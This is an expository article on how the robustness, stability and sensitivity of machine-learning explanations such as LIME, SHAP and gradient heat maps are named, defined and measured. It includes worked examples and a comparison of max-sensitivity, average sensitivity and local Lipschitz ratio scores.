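# Stability, sensitivity and robustness of explanations: what the names mean and how explanations are compared

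## What does it mean for an explanation to change when its input barely does?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of methods for showing people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Many models, especially deep neural networks, have too many learned parameters for anyone to understand a decision by reading them. Researchers therefore build explanation methods, which take a model and one input and return something a person can read, such as a list of weights, a coloured picture or a rule. The explanation usually covers only a single prediction. A loan applicant can learn from it why the bank's model refused her, but not how the model treats applicants in general.

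People who use these explanations tend to expect that if two inputs are nearly alike and the model's predictions for them are nearly the same, the explanations will be too. Some authors call this property stability, others call it robustness, and others measure its opposite, which they call sensitivity. The term "explanation robustness" distinguishes it from the robustness of the model itself.

### Attributions, heat maps and rule sets

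An attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache receive weights in favour of the prediction and the absence of fatigue receives a weight against it. A doctor can check these weights against what she knows about flu. An attribution over six features is a vector of six numbers, so one can subtract, sort or correlate two attributions.

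When the features are the pixels of a photograph, software can display the numbers as a heat map, a picture whose bright areas mark the pixels with the most influence. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed such maps for a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. If the network labels a photograph as a dog, one would expect the bright area to lie over the dog.

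A rule set consists of if-then rules, each with conditions and a predicted label. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 22-year-old with no job and no car who asks for a loan of 10,000. The explanation is the rule "if the applicant is 25 or younger, has no job and wants more than 5,000, then deny." *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) uses several such rules to describe a whole model.

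Three families of attribution methods recur in the literature. Gradient methods, such as Simonyan's early one, compute how fast the model's output would rise or fall with a tiny change in each input number. LIME, by Ribeiro and his co-authors, runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and fits a short linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attribution. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages over every possible order.

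### Why users want the explanation to hold still

Few people treat an explanation as valid for only one input. A loan officer who learns that an applicant was refused because of income and debt will assume the same about the next applicant, whose income is a few euros higher. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that similar inputs should have similar explanations, mainly because users apply an explanation to inputs that look similar to them and may act on a mistake if it does not hold there.

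In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argue that an explanation that is valid around a point, whatever its form, should stay roughly constant near that point. They also argue that someone who wants to predict what the model will do with similar inputs can use a robust explanation in place of the model, at least in a small neighbourhood.

Subhash and her co-authors took a photograph of a bull mastiff and searched for a slight alteration that would change the heat map for a network called ResNet as much as possible. They found one that a human eye can hardly detect. The network gave the same breed for both photographs, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the two heat maps looked remarkably different. Someone could use this sensitivity to mislead people. They give the example of medical images, where an invisible alteration could draw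 a heat map away from a malignant tumour without changing the diagnosis.

The same requirement applies to counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as asking for a smaller loan. According to *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), if two inputs are similar and the model makes the same prediction for both, their counterfactuals should be similar too. The survey cites a 2021 finding by Slack and colleagues that standard methods can fail this requirement, and treats this as a question of fairness. That seems right, because two almost identical applicants who are both refused could otherwise receive quite different advice about how to get a loan.

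### Four choices in every test

To test how robust an explanation is, a tester explains the original input and some altered versions of it, then compares the explanations. The tester has to choose what to perturb, which perturbed inputs to count, how to compare two explanations, and how to combine the comparisons into a single robustness score. There is no standard for making these choices. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations, including their robustness, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. They describe a field without agreement on which metrics are appropriate.

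Most tests perturb the single input being explained. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added small random numbers to images of handwritten digits. Such noise suits pixels but not a loan form, where a feature like the number of cars owned must be a whole number. So for a dataset of criminal defendants whose features are categories, they looked for pairs of similar cases among the roughly 600 real ones in their test data. A tester can also change only one attribute, such as gender. Rule sets that describe a whole model don't depend on any one input, so Lakkaraju and colleagues added noise to an entire dataset of 5,000 synthetic points. They built one explanation from the clean data and another from the noisy data, then checked how far the two agreed.

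The perturbed inputs that count as close to the original form its neighbourhood. Testers usually define it by a limit on distance and a condition on the prediction. The definition in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) is typical, and includes only points within a given radius that give the same model output. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, require the same predicted label, but inputs with the same label can still have very different scores. If a model refuses every application with a risk score above 0.5, applications at 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label, though an explanation could reasonably differ between a borderline refusal and a certain one. Testers also have to put income, age and the other features on a common scale before a distance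 of 0.1 means anything.

A comparison measure takes two explanations and returns one number for how similar or different they are. It may subtract one explanation's weights from the other's, compare only the order of the features, or count the rules that two rule sets share. Each option misses something that another would detect.

The tester then has one number per perturbed input, often dozens in all, and must reduce them to a single score. Many authors use the maximum, the worst change anywhere in the neighbourhood, which suits cases where someone may be trying to manipulate the explanation. But a few unusual points can determine the maximum, as Subhash and colleagues point out, so other authors use the mean, which random sampling can estimate without any search. The true maximum is hard to find. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed their search program 200 evaluations per input for most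 methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which run more slowly. A shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum, so this difference favoured LIME and SHAP. They still concluded that methods of this type, which work by querying the model, were more prone to instability than gradient methods, and the difference in search length does not weaken that conclusion.

A 2022 test by Agarwal and colleagues illustrates all four choices. One of their datasets, German Credit, holds the records of 1,000 bank clients, and the model labels each client a good or bad credit risk. The researchers drew 100 clients from the test data and made 50 slightly altered copies of each, all of which had to keep the client's predicted label. They measured the percentage change in the explanation relative to the change in the input or in the model's internal workings, and kept the largest value for each client. Across the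 study's three datasets, none of the seven explanation methods was completely stable. SmoothGrad, a gradient method that averages over many noisy copies of the input, was the most stable on average.

LIME draws its altered copies at random, and common implementations of SHAP also sample, so either method can return different numbers on two runs for the same application. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) measures this repeatability alone, with 50 runs per input and no perturbation of the input. A tester who perturbs an input and sees LIME's weights change should first know how much they change between runs on the same input.

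### A robust explanation and a robust model

Model robustness means that the prediction changes little when the input changes. It is easy to confuse with explanation robustness, but either can exist without the other.

A linear model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so its gradient is the same everywhere. If the weights are very large, a small change in an input such as income changes the prediction a great deal but leaves a gradient explanation unchanged. The opposite happens with the function f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x). Its graph stays within 0.001 of a straight line, but its slope, 1 + cos(1000x), varies between 0 and 2. Moving from x = 0 to x = 0.00314 raises the output by only about 0.003 but reduces the gradient from 2 to almost 0, so a gradient explanation that showed the feature as very important now shows it as unimportant.

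Real networks behave somewhat like that second function. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports an experiment that added noise to small colour photographs and measured an image classifier's accuracy and the correlation between the old and new heat maps. At low noise levels, accuracy fell only mildly while the correlation fell considerably. A photograph can keep its label while the probability behind it shifts, so accuracy can miss changes in the model's output, but the ResNet example rules this out for at least one image. The robustness of a model and the robustness of its explanations are still related. Subhash and colleagues report a proof by Tan and Tian that robust models yield more robust explanations than their non-robust counterparts.

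Sometimes an explanation should change even when its input barely does. *ExSum* (2022) describes a decision tree, a model that sends each input down a branching series of questions, and two inputs that differ only in one feature, which is 2.99 in one and 3.01 in the other. The tree's first question separates them, so the model probably uses quite different features for each after that. A correct explanation has to show this difference, even if both branches end in the same answer. Robustness here conflicts with faithfulness, which is how correctly an explanation reflects what the model computes.

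Requiring the predicted label to stay the same does not remove the conflict. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network on artificial data and perturbed a point without changing its predicted class. Some of the perturbed points still lay far from the original in the network's internal representation, and close to points of the other class. They argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour varies, and that a test based only on the distance between inputs penalises a method for correctly showing this variation.

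How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discuss an image classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise. An engineer debugging the model needs to see the noise, however erratic it makes the heat map. Someone who wants to learn about the thing the model predicts is better served by seeing the features the model relies on consistently. They suggest that for this reader the explanation may have to be even more robust than the model. The loan applicant has both needs, because she wants to know exactly why the bank refused her and also wants to act on the answer next month, when her details will have changed a little.

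### One refusal and three near-copies

A constructed example illustrates the difficulty of comparing explanations. A bank's model refuses a loan, and an explanation method attributes the refusal to six features, giving the attribution A = (0.40, 0.30, 0.12, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03). A tester makes three slightly different versions of the application. The model refuses all three, and the method returns the attributions B, C and D.

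| Feature | A (original) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Existing debt | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Loan amount | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Time in current job | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Age | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Number of earlier loans | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

In B, the two main reasons hardly move and the four minor ones change places. An applicant who is told only the top two reasons wouldn't notice the difference, but an auditor checking for age discrimination would, because age moved from fifth place to third.

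C swaps the top two features and leaves the four minor ones unchanged. If the bank's letter names one main reason, that reason changes from income to debt, and the applicant may spend the next year trying to reduce debt instead of raising income.

D is three times A, so the features keep their order and proportions, but every number has changed. Whether that matters depends on what the numbers mean. SHAP values add up to the gap between this prediction and the model's average prediction. The weights sum to 1 in A and to 3 in D, so exact SHAP values could go from A to D only if that gap had tripled. A test that holds the model's score nearly constant would rule that out, but a test that requires only the same label might allow it. A gradient method has no such constraint, and D would mean that the model's output is three times as steep at the new point.

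The auditor has reason to say that B has changed the most of the three, and the applicant has reason to say C. Anyone who takes the size of the weights literally will say D.

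## Why do authors call one property stability, sensitivity or robustness?

The early papers that later authors cite for these words date from about 2017 to 2019, and even then one pair of authors used all three in the same paper. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola put "robustness" in the title of the workshop paper they released in June 2018. In the text, they took a measure of "stability" from calculus, looked at the "sensitivity" of several explanation methods to noise, and concluded that some methods were more prone to "instability" than others. Roughly, robustness is what they want an explanation to have, and stability is the mathematical idea they use to measure it.

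The order disappears in another paper they released the same month, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), which presents a network that supplies its own explanations. The network predicts with a weighted sum, as a linear model does, but computes a new set of weights for each input, and those weights are the explanation. During training, a penalty keeps the weights from changing quickly between neighbouring inputs. The title uses the word "robust", but the three qualities they ask of an explanation are explicitness, faithfulness and stability. They call the penalty a robustness loss in one place and write elsewhere that it trades performance against stability. The two words seem to mean the same thing here.

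Ghorbani, Abid and Zou called explanations "fragile" in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, published at a conference in 2019, though Subhash and colleagues cite a 2017 version. Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018) used "stability". According to Dembinsky and colleagues, they meant that an explanation should withstand slight changes to the input that don't change the prediction. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues used "sensitivity" in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019). *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) returned to "robustness" for a quality that the inventors of self-explaining networks had listed as "stability".

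Authors still use different names for this property. In 2023 Hedström and colleagues published Quantus, a software toolkit for scoring explanations, which groups some of its metrics under "robustness". Nauta and colleagues used "continuity" instead in a review published the same year. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) also uses "robustness" in its title.

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 explanation methods on models that read receipts, forms and other documents, and it uses all three words within a few lines. Its two robustness metrics, max sensitivity and average sensitivity, measure the stability of explanations under small perturbations. A lower max sensitivity means a more robust explanation.

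### High robustness, low sensitivity

Authors may use different names partly because sensitivity is the only one of the three for which a higher value is worse. A measure of how much an explanation changes increases as the explanation gets worse, so "sensitivity" is a natural name for it.

The title of Yeh and colleagues' paper fits this account. It pairs sensitivity with infidelity, which measures the mismatch between the importance an explanation assigns to features and the features' observed effect on the model. Both terms name faults, so lower values are better.

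The vocabulary of surveys also fits this pattern. Dembinsky and colleagues tabulate 30 earlier reviews of explanation methods and metrics, along with any list of desirable qualities each review uses. Four of the lists include stability, three include robustness, and two use Nauta's set of properties, which includes continuity. None includes sensitivity. So authors tend to use an approving word for the quality they want and keep "sensitivity" for the number they compute.

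This is only a tendency, because authors sometimes use the name of a fault in a list of desirable properties. Quantus has a group of metrics called "complexity", which test whether an explanation is concise. Belaid and colleagues (2022) have a category called "fragility", which Dembinsky and colleagues describe as resilience against malicious manipulation, nearly the opposite of the word's usual meaning.

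For individual scores, whether the score rises or falls as the explanation changes more is an even worse guide to the name. The relative stability scores that Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2022 rise when the explanation changes more, so an unstable method gets a high "stability" score. The ratio that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, also rises when the explanation changes more, but Subhash and colleagues call it "local-stability".

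If a change of 0.1 in the input moves one method's attribution by at most 0.1 and another's by at most 0.5, the ratios are 1 and 5, and the first method is more robust. A reader who saw these ratios in a column headed "stability" would probably pick the second method, because a higher number would seem to mean more stability.

In an otherwise careful survey, Subhash and colleagues treat "robustness" and "sensitivity" as alternatives, writing that "robustness or sensitivity measures how much the explanation is prone to change". Taken literally, this means that an explanation that changes a great deal is very robust. They clearly don't mean this, since they write later that users expect and trust robust explanations.

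Dembinsky and colleagues deal with the problem by converting every distance between explanations into a similarity, so a higher number always means closer agreement. The table below lists the property and the score separately where a higher score means less of the property.

| Authors | Year | Word | Is a high value good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, workshop paper | 2018 | robustness | Yes for the property, no for their score |
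| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, self-explaining networks | 2018 | stability | Yes for the property |
| Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec | 2018 | stability | Yes |
| Yeh and colleagues | 2019 | sensitivity | No |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | 2019 | fragile | No |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 2022 | stability | Yes for the property, no for their scores |
| Subhash and colleagues | 2022 | robustness / sensitivity | Yes for robustness, no for sensitivity |
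| Hedström and colleagues (Quantus) | 2023 | robustness | Yes for the property |
| Nauta and colleagues | 2023 | continuity | Yes |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | 2025 | continuity | Yes |
| Saifullah and colleagues | 2026 | robustness | Yes for the property, no for both scores |

Saifullah and colleagues explicitly state how the two directions are related, but only to explain how to read the score. The claim that direction influenced anyone's choice of word is an inference from titles and definitions.

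### Words from neighbouring fields

Another possible reason is that each word came from an older field along with that field's ideas, though the evidence for this is uneven.

The evidence for a name's origin is best for "robustness". Researchers in adversarial machine learning call a model robust if it withstands inputs that someone has altered slightly to make it fail. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola never say that they took the word from this field, but their citations make it likely. They note in a footnote to their definition that work on adversarial attacks uses the same mathematical notion, and the two papers they cite for this, by Hein and Andriushchenko and by Weng and colleagues, both have "robustness" in their titles. They also end by suggesting that adversarial training methods could inspire ways to make explanations robust, and that other notions of robustness from that literature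 could serve as further tests.

"Robustness" has also long been used in statistics, for methods that a few extreme data points cannot spoil. Statistics seems a less likely source of the name, at least for this paper, because it cites nothing on robust statistics.

They do name calculus as the source of "stability". They write that it offers several notions of a function's stability, and they choose Lipschitz continuity, which limits how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input. They apply it only within small neighbourhoods of inputs, since there is no reason to expect similar explanations for very different inputs. The paper on self-explaining networks uses a variant of this condition.

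Learning theory and feature selection also use the word "stable", but this does not show that work on explanations borrowed it from them, and the workshop paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola cites neither field for the word. In learning theory, an algorithm is stable if the model it learns changes little when someone removes one example from the training data. In feature selection, a procedure is stable if it picks nearly the same features from different samples. Both definitions concern changes to a dataset, whereas most tests of explanations change the single input being explained. The resemblance is closer for explanations of a whole model, such as the rule sets that Lakkaraju and colleagues built from clean and noisy versions of the same data. Their paper has both "robust" and "stable" in its title.

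"Sensitivity" is closely related to the derivative, which measures how fast a function's output changes with its input. Subhash and colleagues describe the sensitivity of any function in these terms. They also show that as the neighbourhood shrinks towards a single point, the ratio they call local-stability approaches the size of the explanation's gradient, provided the explanation is smooth enough to have one. Yet this score, the closest to a derivative, is called "stability", while Yeh's max-sensitivity records the largest change in the neighbourhood without dividing by the distance. The older meaning of "sensitivity" makes the choice of word understandable, but it does not explain which score got which name.

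Authors who adopt a list of properties or a toolkit often adopt its terms too, without needing a theory of what the words mean. Dembinsky and colleagues find the same account of stability in Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018), Carvalho and colleagues (2019) and Molnar (2020). Bommer and colleagues (2024) use the Quantus scheme and so write "robustness". Le and colleagues (2023) sort their metrics by Nauta's properties and so use "continuity". The four criteria of Saifullah and colleagues (axiomatic soundness, faithfulness, complexity and robustness) match four of the six groups in Quantus.

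### Keeping the explanation apart from the model

Dembinsky and colleagues are unusual in giving a reason for their choice of word. They write "continuity" instead of "stability" or "robustness" to reduce possible confusion with model robustness. For example, "the system is robust to noise" could mean that the predictions hold, that the explanations hold, or both. The difference matters for the ResNet photographs, where only the explanation changed.

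The wish to avoid confusion can explain why someone in 2025 would want a fourth word, but not why authors in 2018 and 2019 chose differently among the other three. "Stability", "sensitivity" and "robustness" are all ambiguous, because people use them to describe models as well. Dembinsky and colleagues themselves speak of stable models at the start of the section where they explain their choice, and they reject both "stability" and "robustness" because of this ambiguity.

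An easier remedy is to say what is robust or sensitive. Subhash and colleagues distinguish "explanation sensitivity" from "model sensitivity", and the 2019 title similarly uses "interpretability robustness". These phrases are longer, but newcomers can understand them without a glossary, and writers can discuss both properties in one sentence.

### Attempts to agree on a term

Subhash and colleagues tried to sort out the vocabulary. They went through five years of papers from two large machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, followed the citations, and searched for the key terms they had found. They complain that one work may call a property robustness while another calls it stability or even fidelity. They reduce the many properties to four, one of which has the heading "Robustness / Sensitivity". This heading usefully shows that the two literatures belong together, but it leaves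 authors without a recommended term. In the detailed part of the survey, almost every subheading begins with "sensitivity".

Nauta and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and arrived at 12 properties. Dembinsky and colleagues credit that list for the term "continuity", meaning the smoothness of an explanation. They reduced the properties to seven and kept "continuity", with the condition that explaining similar things should yield similar explanations.

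"Continuity" avoids the confusion with model robustness, but a function that is continuous in the mathematical sense can still change arbitrarily fast. Continuity only requires that the output change as little as one likes for small enough changes in the input. For example, a gradient explanation of the rippled line f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x) is continuous everywhere but far from robust.

Conversely, Subhash and colleagues point out that a limit on the largest change in an explanation does not require continuity, because the explanation can still jump within the limit. Continuity also fits rule sets poorly. A rule may change from "25 or younger" to "26 or younger", or lose a condition, but a list of conditions cannot change by ever smaller amounts. Readers with some mathematics may therefore take "continuity" as a precise claim that writers who use the word do not intend. Lipschitz continuity,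 which limits the rate of change, would be nearer to what those writers want, at least for attributions.

The proposals also differ in what the property covers, so authors who agreed on a name could still test different things. Both surveys include changes to the input and changes to the model. They disagree about changes to the settings that a user must choose for many explanation methods, such as the number of samples. Subhash and colleagues place these changes under robustness and sensitivity, while Dembinsky and colleagues place them under consistency, a separate property that also covers repeatability.

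Sorting other people's terms is also error-prone. Dembinsky and colleagues list the paper on self-explaining networks among those that use "robustness", although that paper calls the quality "stability". They do the same with a 2023 survey by Alangari and colleagues, although their own table of reviews gives its term as "stability". They also use the old words themselves, writing in a passage on combining scores that "worst-case stability" can serve to quantify robustness. These lapses don't undermine their classification of the metrics, but they show that even people trying to separate the words can use them interchangeably.

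There is little recent evidence on whether any of the proposed names has taken hold, and it does not favour "continuity". Dembinsky and Dengel, who helped choose that word in the 2025 review, also co-wrote *DocXEval* (2026) with Saifullah and colleagues. *DocXEval* cites the review but still calls the category "robustness". Conti, Parafita and Brando, also writing in 2026, use "stability" in their title to mean repeatability. These papers are too few to show what the whole field does, but they do show that the review did not settle the choice of name, even for its own authors.

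Software may be part of the reason. Saifullah and colleagues took the code for their max sensitivity score, along with the name, from Captum, a library of explanation methods, and extended it to models that make many predictions for one document. Renaming the score would make it harder for readers to find the implementation or compare results with earlier papers. A category heading is much easier to change, so "sensitivity" will probably remain the name of a score whichever word authors eventually choose for the property.

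## Which formulas stand behind the three names?

Three formulas recur in papers on stability, sensitivity and robustness. All of them compare the explanation of an input with the explanations of its neighbours. They differ in whether they take the largest or the mean change in the explanation, and in whether they divide that change by the distance between the two inputs.

In the formulas below, x is the original input, y is a perturbed input, r is the radius of the neighbourhood, and e(x) is the attribution a method returns for x. Double bars give the length of a vector, so ‖y − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs and ‖e(y) − e(x)‖ is the distance between their explanations.

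### Max-sensitivity, average sensitivity and the local Lipschitz ratio

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation anywhere in the neighbourhood:

max-sensitivity(x) = max ‖e(y) − e(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

A value of 0 means that the explanation is the same throughout the neighbourhood. The formula has no condition on the prediction, so it includes neighbours that the model classifies differently, for which most people would expect a different explanation.

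Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, added the condition and defined average sensitivity:

average sensitivity(x) = ∫ D(e(x), e(z)) P(z) dz, over all z in N

Here N is the set of neighbours z that lie within distance r of x and receive the same prediction. D is any distance between two explanations, and P is a probability distribution centred on x that determines how much each neighbour counts. In practice, testers draw neighbours at random and take the ordinary mean of the changes. Bhatt and colleagues also restate max-sensitivity for the set N, whereas Saifullah and colleagues place no condition on the prediction in either score. Two papers can therefore report max-sensitivity at the same radius but test different neighbours.

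The local Lipschitz ratio, from the 2018 workshop paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, divides each change in the explanation by the change in the input before taking the maximum:

L(x) = max ‖e(y) − e(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖, over all y other than x with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The original uses f for the explanation, while most papers use f for the model. It also has "argmax", which strictly means the input at which the ratio is largest, not the largest ratio itself.

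### How the scores relate

If the ratio is L, each neighbour's explanation differs from the original by at most L times the neighbour's distance from x. That distance is at most r, so max-sensitivity is at most L times r, as Yeh and colleagues point out.

The reverse does not hold, because a modest change in the explanation over a tiny distance can make the ratio very large even when max-sensitivity is low. Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network is made of flat pieces joined at creases, and its gradient is constant on each piece but jumps at the creases. As an input approaches a crease, the ratio grows without limit, while max-sensitivity never exceeds the size of the largest jump.

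An invented example with a single feature and r = 0.01 shows the difference. One explanation is constant except for one jump of 0.1 at a distance of 0.001 from x. The other is linear, with a slope of 10.

| Score | Explanation with a jump | Explanation with slope 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Max-sensitivity | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Local Lipschitz ratio | 100 | 10 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.045 | 0.05 |

The sloping explanation changes most at the edge of the neighbourhood, by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, which equals the jump. The jump happens over a distance of 0.001, so its ratio is 0.1 / 0.001 = 100. The neighbourhood is 0.02 wide, and the part beyond the jump is 0.009 wide. If every neighbour is equally likely, the explanation with the jump changes by 0.1 for 45% of them and not at all for the rest, an average of 0.045. The sloping explanation changes by between 0 and 0.1, an average of 0.05.

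The two are equally robust by max-sensitivity, but the jump is ten times worse by the ratio and slightly better by the average. The ratio exaggerates the problem for an applicant whose details will change by about 0.01, since her explanation never changes by more than 0.1. It is more useful to someone worried about manipulation, because a high ratio means that a barely noticeable change in the input can change the explanation a lot.

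The radius also affects the scores, so a max-sensitivity reported without its radius is almost meaningless. With r = 0.0005, the neighbourhood ends before the jump, and the first explanation scores a perfect 0 on all three formulas. With r = 0.1, its max-sensitivity is still 0.1, but the sloping explanation's has risen to 1.

### Estimating a maximum

It is impossible to check every point in a neighbourhood, so Yeh and colleagues drew 50 random points around each image, letting each pixel change by up to 0.1, and kept the largest change in the explanation. Saifullah and colleagues also sampled at random, adding uniform noise between −r and r separately to each type of input that a document model takes.

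Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead search for the maximum with Bayesian optimisation, because most explanation methods have no usable derivative to guide the search. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical estimate of the ratio from the points already tried and uses it to pick the next point. When they compare x only with real test cases, they need no search.

The largest change among the 50 sampled points can be smaller than the largest change in the whole neighbourhood, but never larger, because the points all lie in that neighbourhood. The same is true of a search, which reports only the largest change it finds. A sampled mean can be too high or too low.

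In the example with the jump, the ratio reaches 100 only right at the jump. A test with 50 random points would give a value below about 78 half the time, and a test with 10 points would give one below about 43 half the time. Max-sensitivity is easier to estimate in this example, because any point beyond the jump shows the full change of 0.1.

The shortfall can be much larger for real networks. In *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) computed the Lipschitz ratio on 50 photographs with 50 perturbed copies of each. They made the copies either at random or with an adversarial procedure that lowers the model's score for its predicted class. The adversarial copies gave a higher ratio for all seven genuine explanation methods in the test. For one of them, FEM, the average ratio was 58.38 with adversarial copies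 and 6.43 with random ones, so random sampling had found at most about a ninth of the true maximum.

More samples would help, but each one requires computing a new explanation. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, report that measuring one method's average sensitivity took about 22 hours on a graphics card, with only 10 samples per image.

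### Should the ratio be close to 1?

Authors normally treat a lower value of any of these scores as better. Agarwal and colleagues instead write that the Lipschitz ratio should ideally be close to 1, citing a 2021 paper by Alvarez-Melis and others.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who introduced the ratio, write that no single value is ideal for every purpose, so their paper does not support a target of 1. They use the ratio only to compare methods. *Harnessing value from data science in business* (2021) follows them and treats the method with the lower value as more robust.

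A gradient explanation of a linear model is exactly right and has a ratio of 0. If the target were 1, it would count as worse than an explanation whose weights changed as much as the input. The ratio also depends on the input's units. If a bank records income in thousands of euros instead of euros, the distance between two applicants who differ only in income becomes 1,000 times smaller. Their SHAP values stay the same, so the ratio becomes 1,000 times larger.

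The ratio's upper limit also depends on the model, even for a single method. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for SmoothGrad, and for a variant of LIME called C-LIME, the ratio cannot exceed the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the noise the method adds. Agarwal and colleagues do not apply the target of 1 to their own relative stability scores. Where inputs and explanations share a scale, 1 might serve as a rough ceiling, but nothing in the formula makes a ratio of 1 better than 0.5.

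### Tests of the scores themselves

For images, max-sensitivity and average sensitivity rank explanation methods in nearly the same order. In 2023 Stassin and colleagues applied 14 metrics to nine explanation methods and three dummy methods, using 2,000 images from each of two standard collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. Tau between max-sensitivity and average sensitivity was 0.91 and 1.0 for two networks on ImageNet, and 0.88 for one network on CIFAR-10. Twelve methods form 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means that the two metrics ordered three pairs differently, and 0.88 means four.

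This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems. The rankings use scores averaged over 2,000 images, which hides disagreements on individual images. With only 10 samples per image, the estimated maximum will also usually miss a rare large change. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends looking at the maximum even when the average is acceptable, since one large deviation can matter when the stakes are high.

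Two scores can agree and both be wrong, so in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested the scores in two situations where they believed they knew the right answer.

For the first test, they trained a decision tree on 50,000 artificial images of squares, crosses and circles over textured backgrounds. The tree predicted a number that depends on how many of each shape an image contains, with a mean absolute error of 0.033 on 2,000 further images. They read the explanation directly off the tree, weighting each pixel on the path to the prediction by how much splitting on it had improved the sorting of the data. Both sensitivities came out at 0.000, as they expected.

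For the second test, they replaced the explanation with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the prediction with a random number between 0 and 1. They expected a score of 1, which they took to mean a complete lack of robustness. Max-sensitivity was 0.011 and average sensitivity was 0.010, both indicating almost perfect robustness. They concluded that the two scores are unreliable.

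That would be a serious finding, but it is hard to reconcile with the formulas. If a method draws fresh noise for every input, two explanations of one number each differ by about 1.13 on average. Explanations of n numbers differ by roughly √(2n), or about 45 for an image of 1,000 pixels. Neither score has an upper limit of 1. A result of 0.011 suggests that the software rescaled the differences or reused the same noise for neighbouring inputs.

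Miró-Nicolau and colleagues blame a rule that counts only neighbours with a similar prediction. But their formulas limit the distance between inputs and contain no such rule, and fresh noise would give a large value whichever neighbours they counted. The 2023 experiment also provides evidence against their account. Stassin and colleagues included a random map among their dummy methods, and it ranked poorly on both sensitivities, as it should.

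The first test also has a problem, because even a correct explanation of a decision tree can change abruptly at a threshold. The score of 0 shows that the explanations didn't change under these particular perturbations, not that a correct explanation will always score 0.

### The explanation that never changes

If a bank gave every applicant the same six weights, whatever the application contained, all three scores would be 0, the best possible value, but the explanation would be worthless. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection to their own score. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) raises it too and warns against using sensitivity as the only measure of an explanation.

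The objection holds in practice too. Stassin and colleagues tested dummy methods, including a fixed map that is brightest in the middle of every image, and this map scored best on both sensitivities. The Lipschitz ratio also placed a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in a photograph, among the best methods. Stassin and colleagues consider this result inconsistent with the purpose of the ratio, because noise creates new edges. But the filter's output changes roughly in proportion to the pixels, so a low ratio may well be correct. The filter fails as an explanation because it ignores the model, and none of the three formulas can detect that.

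One answer to the objection is to build the model's behaviour into the robustness score. Xu-Darme and colleagues demonstrate the problem with Fake-CAM, a mock method that returns the same map for every image (0 in the top-left corner and 1 everywhere else) and so has a Lipschitz ratio of 0.00. They propose a different score, local surrogate stability, which treats an explanation as a set of slopes that predict how the model's output will change. The tester uses the explanations of an image and a perturbed copy to make two separate predictions of the model's output at the midpoint between them. If both explanations describe the model well, the two predictions nearly agree. The score is the largest disagreement in the neighbourhood, divided by the distance between the two images, so lower is better.

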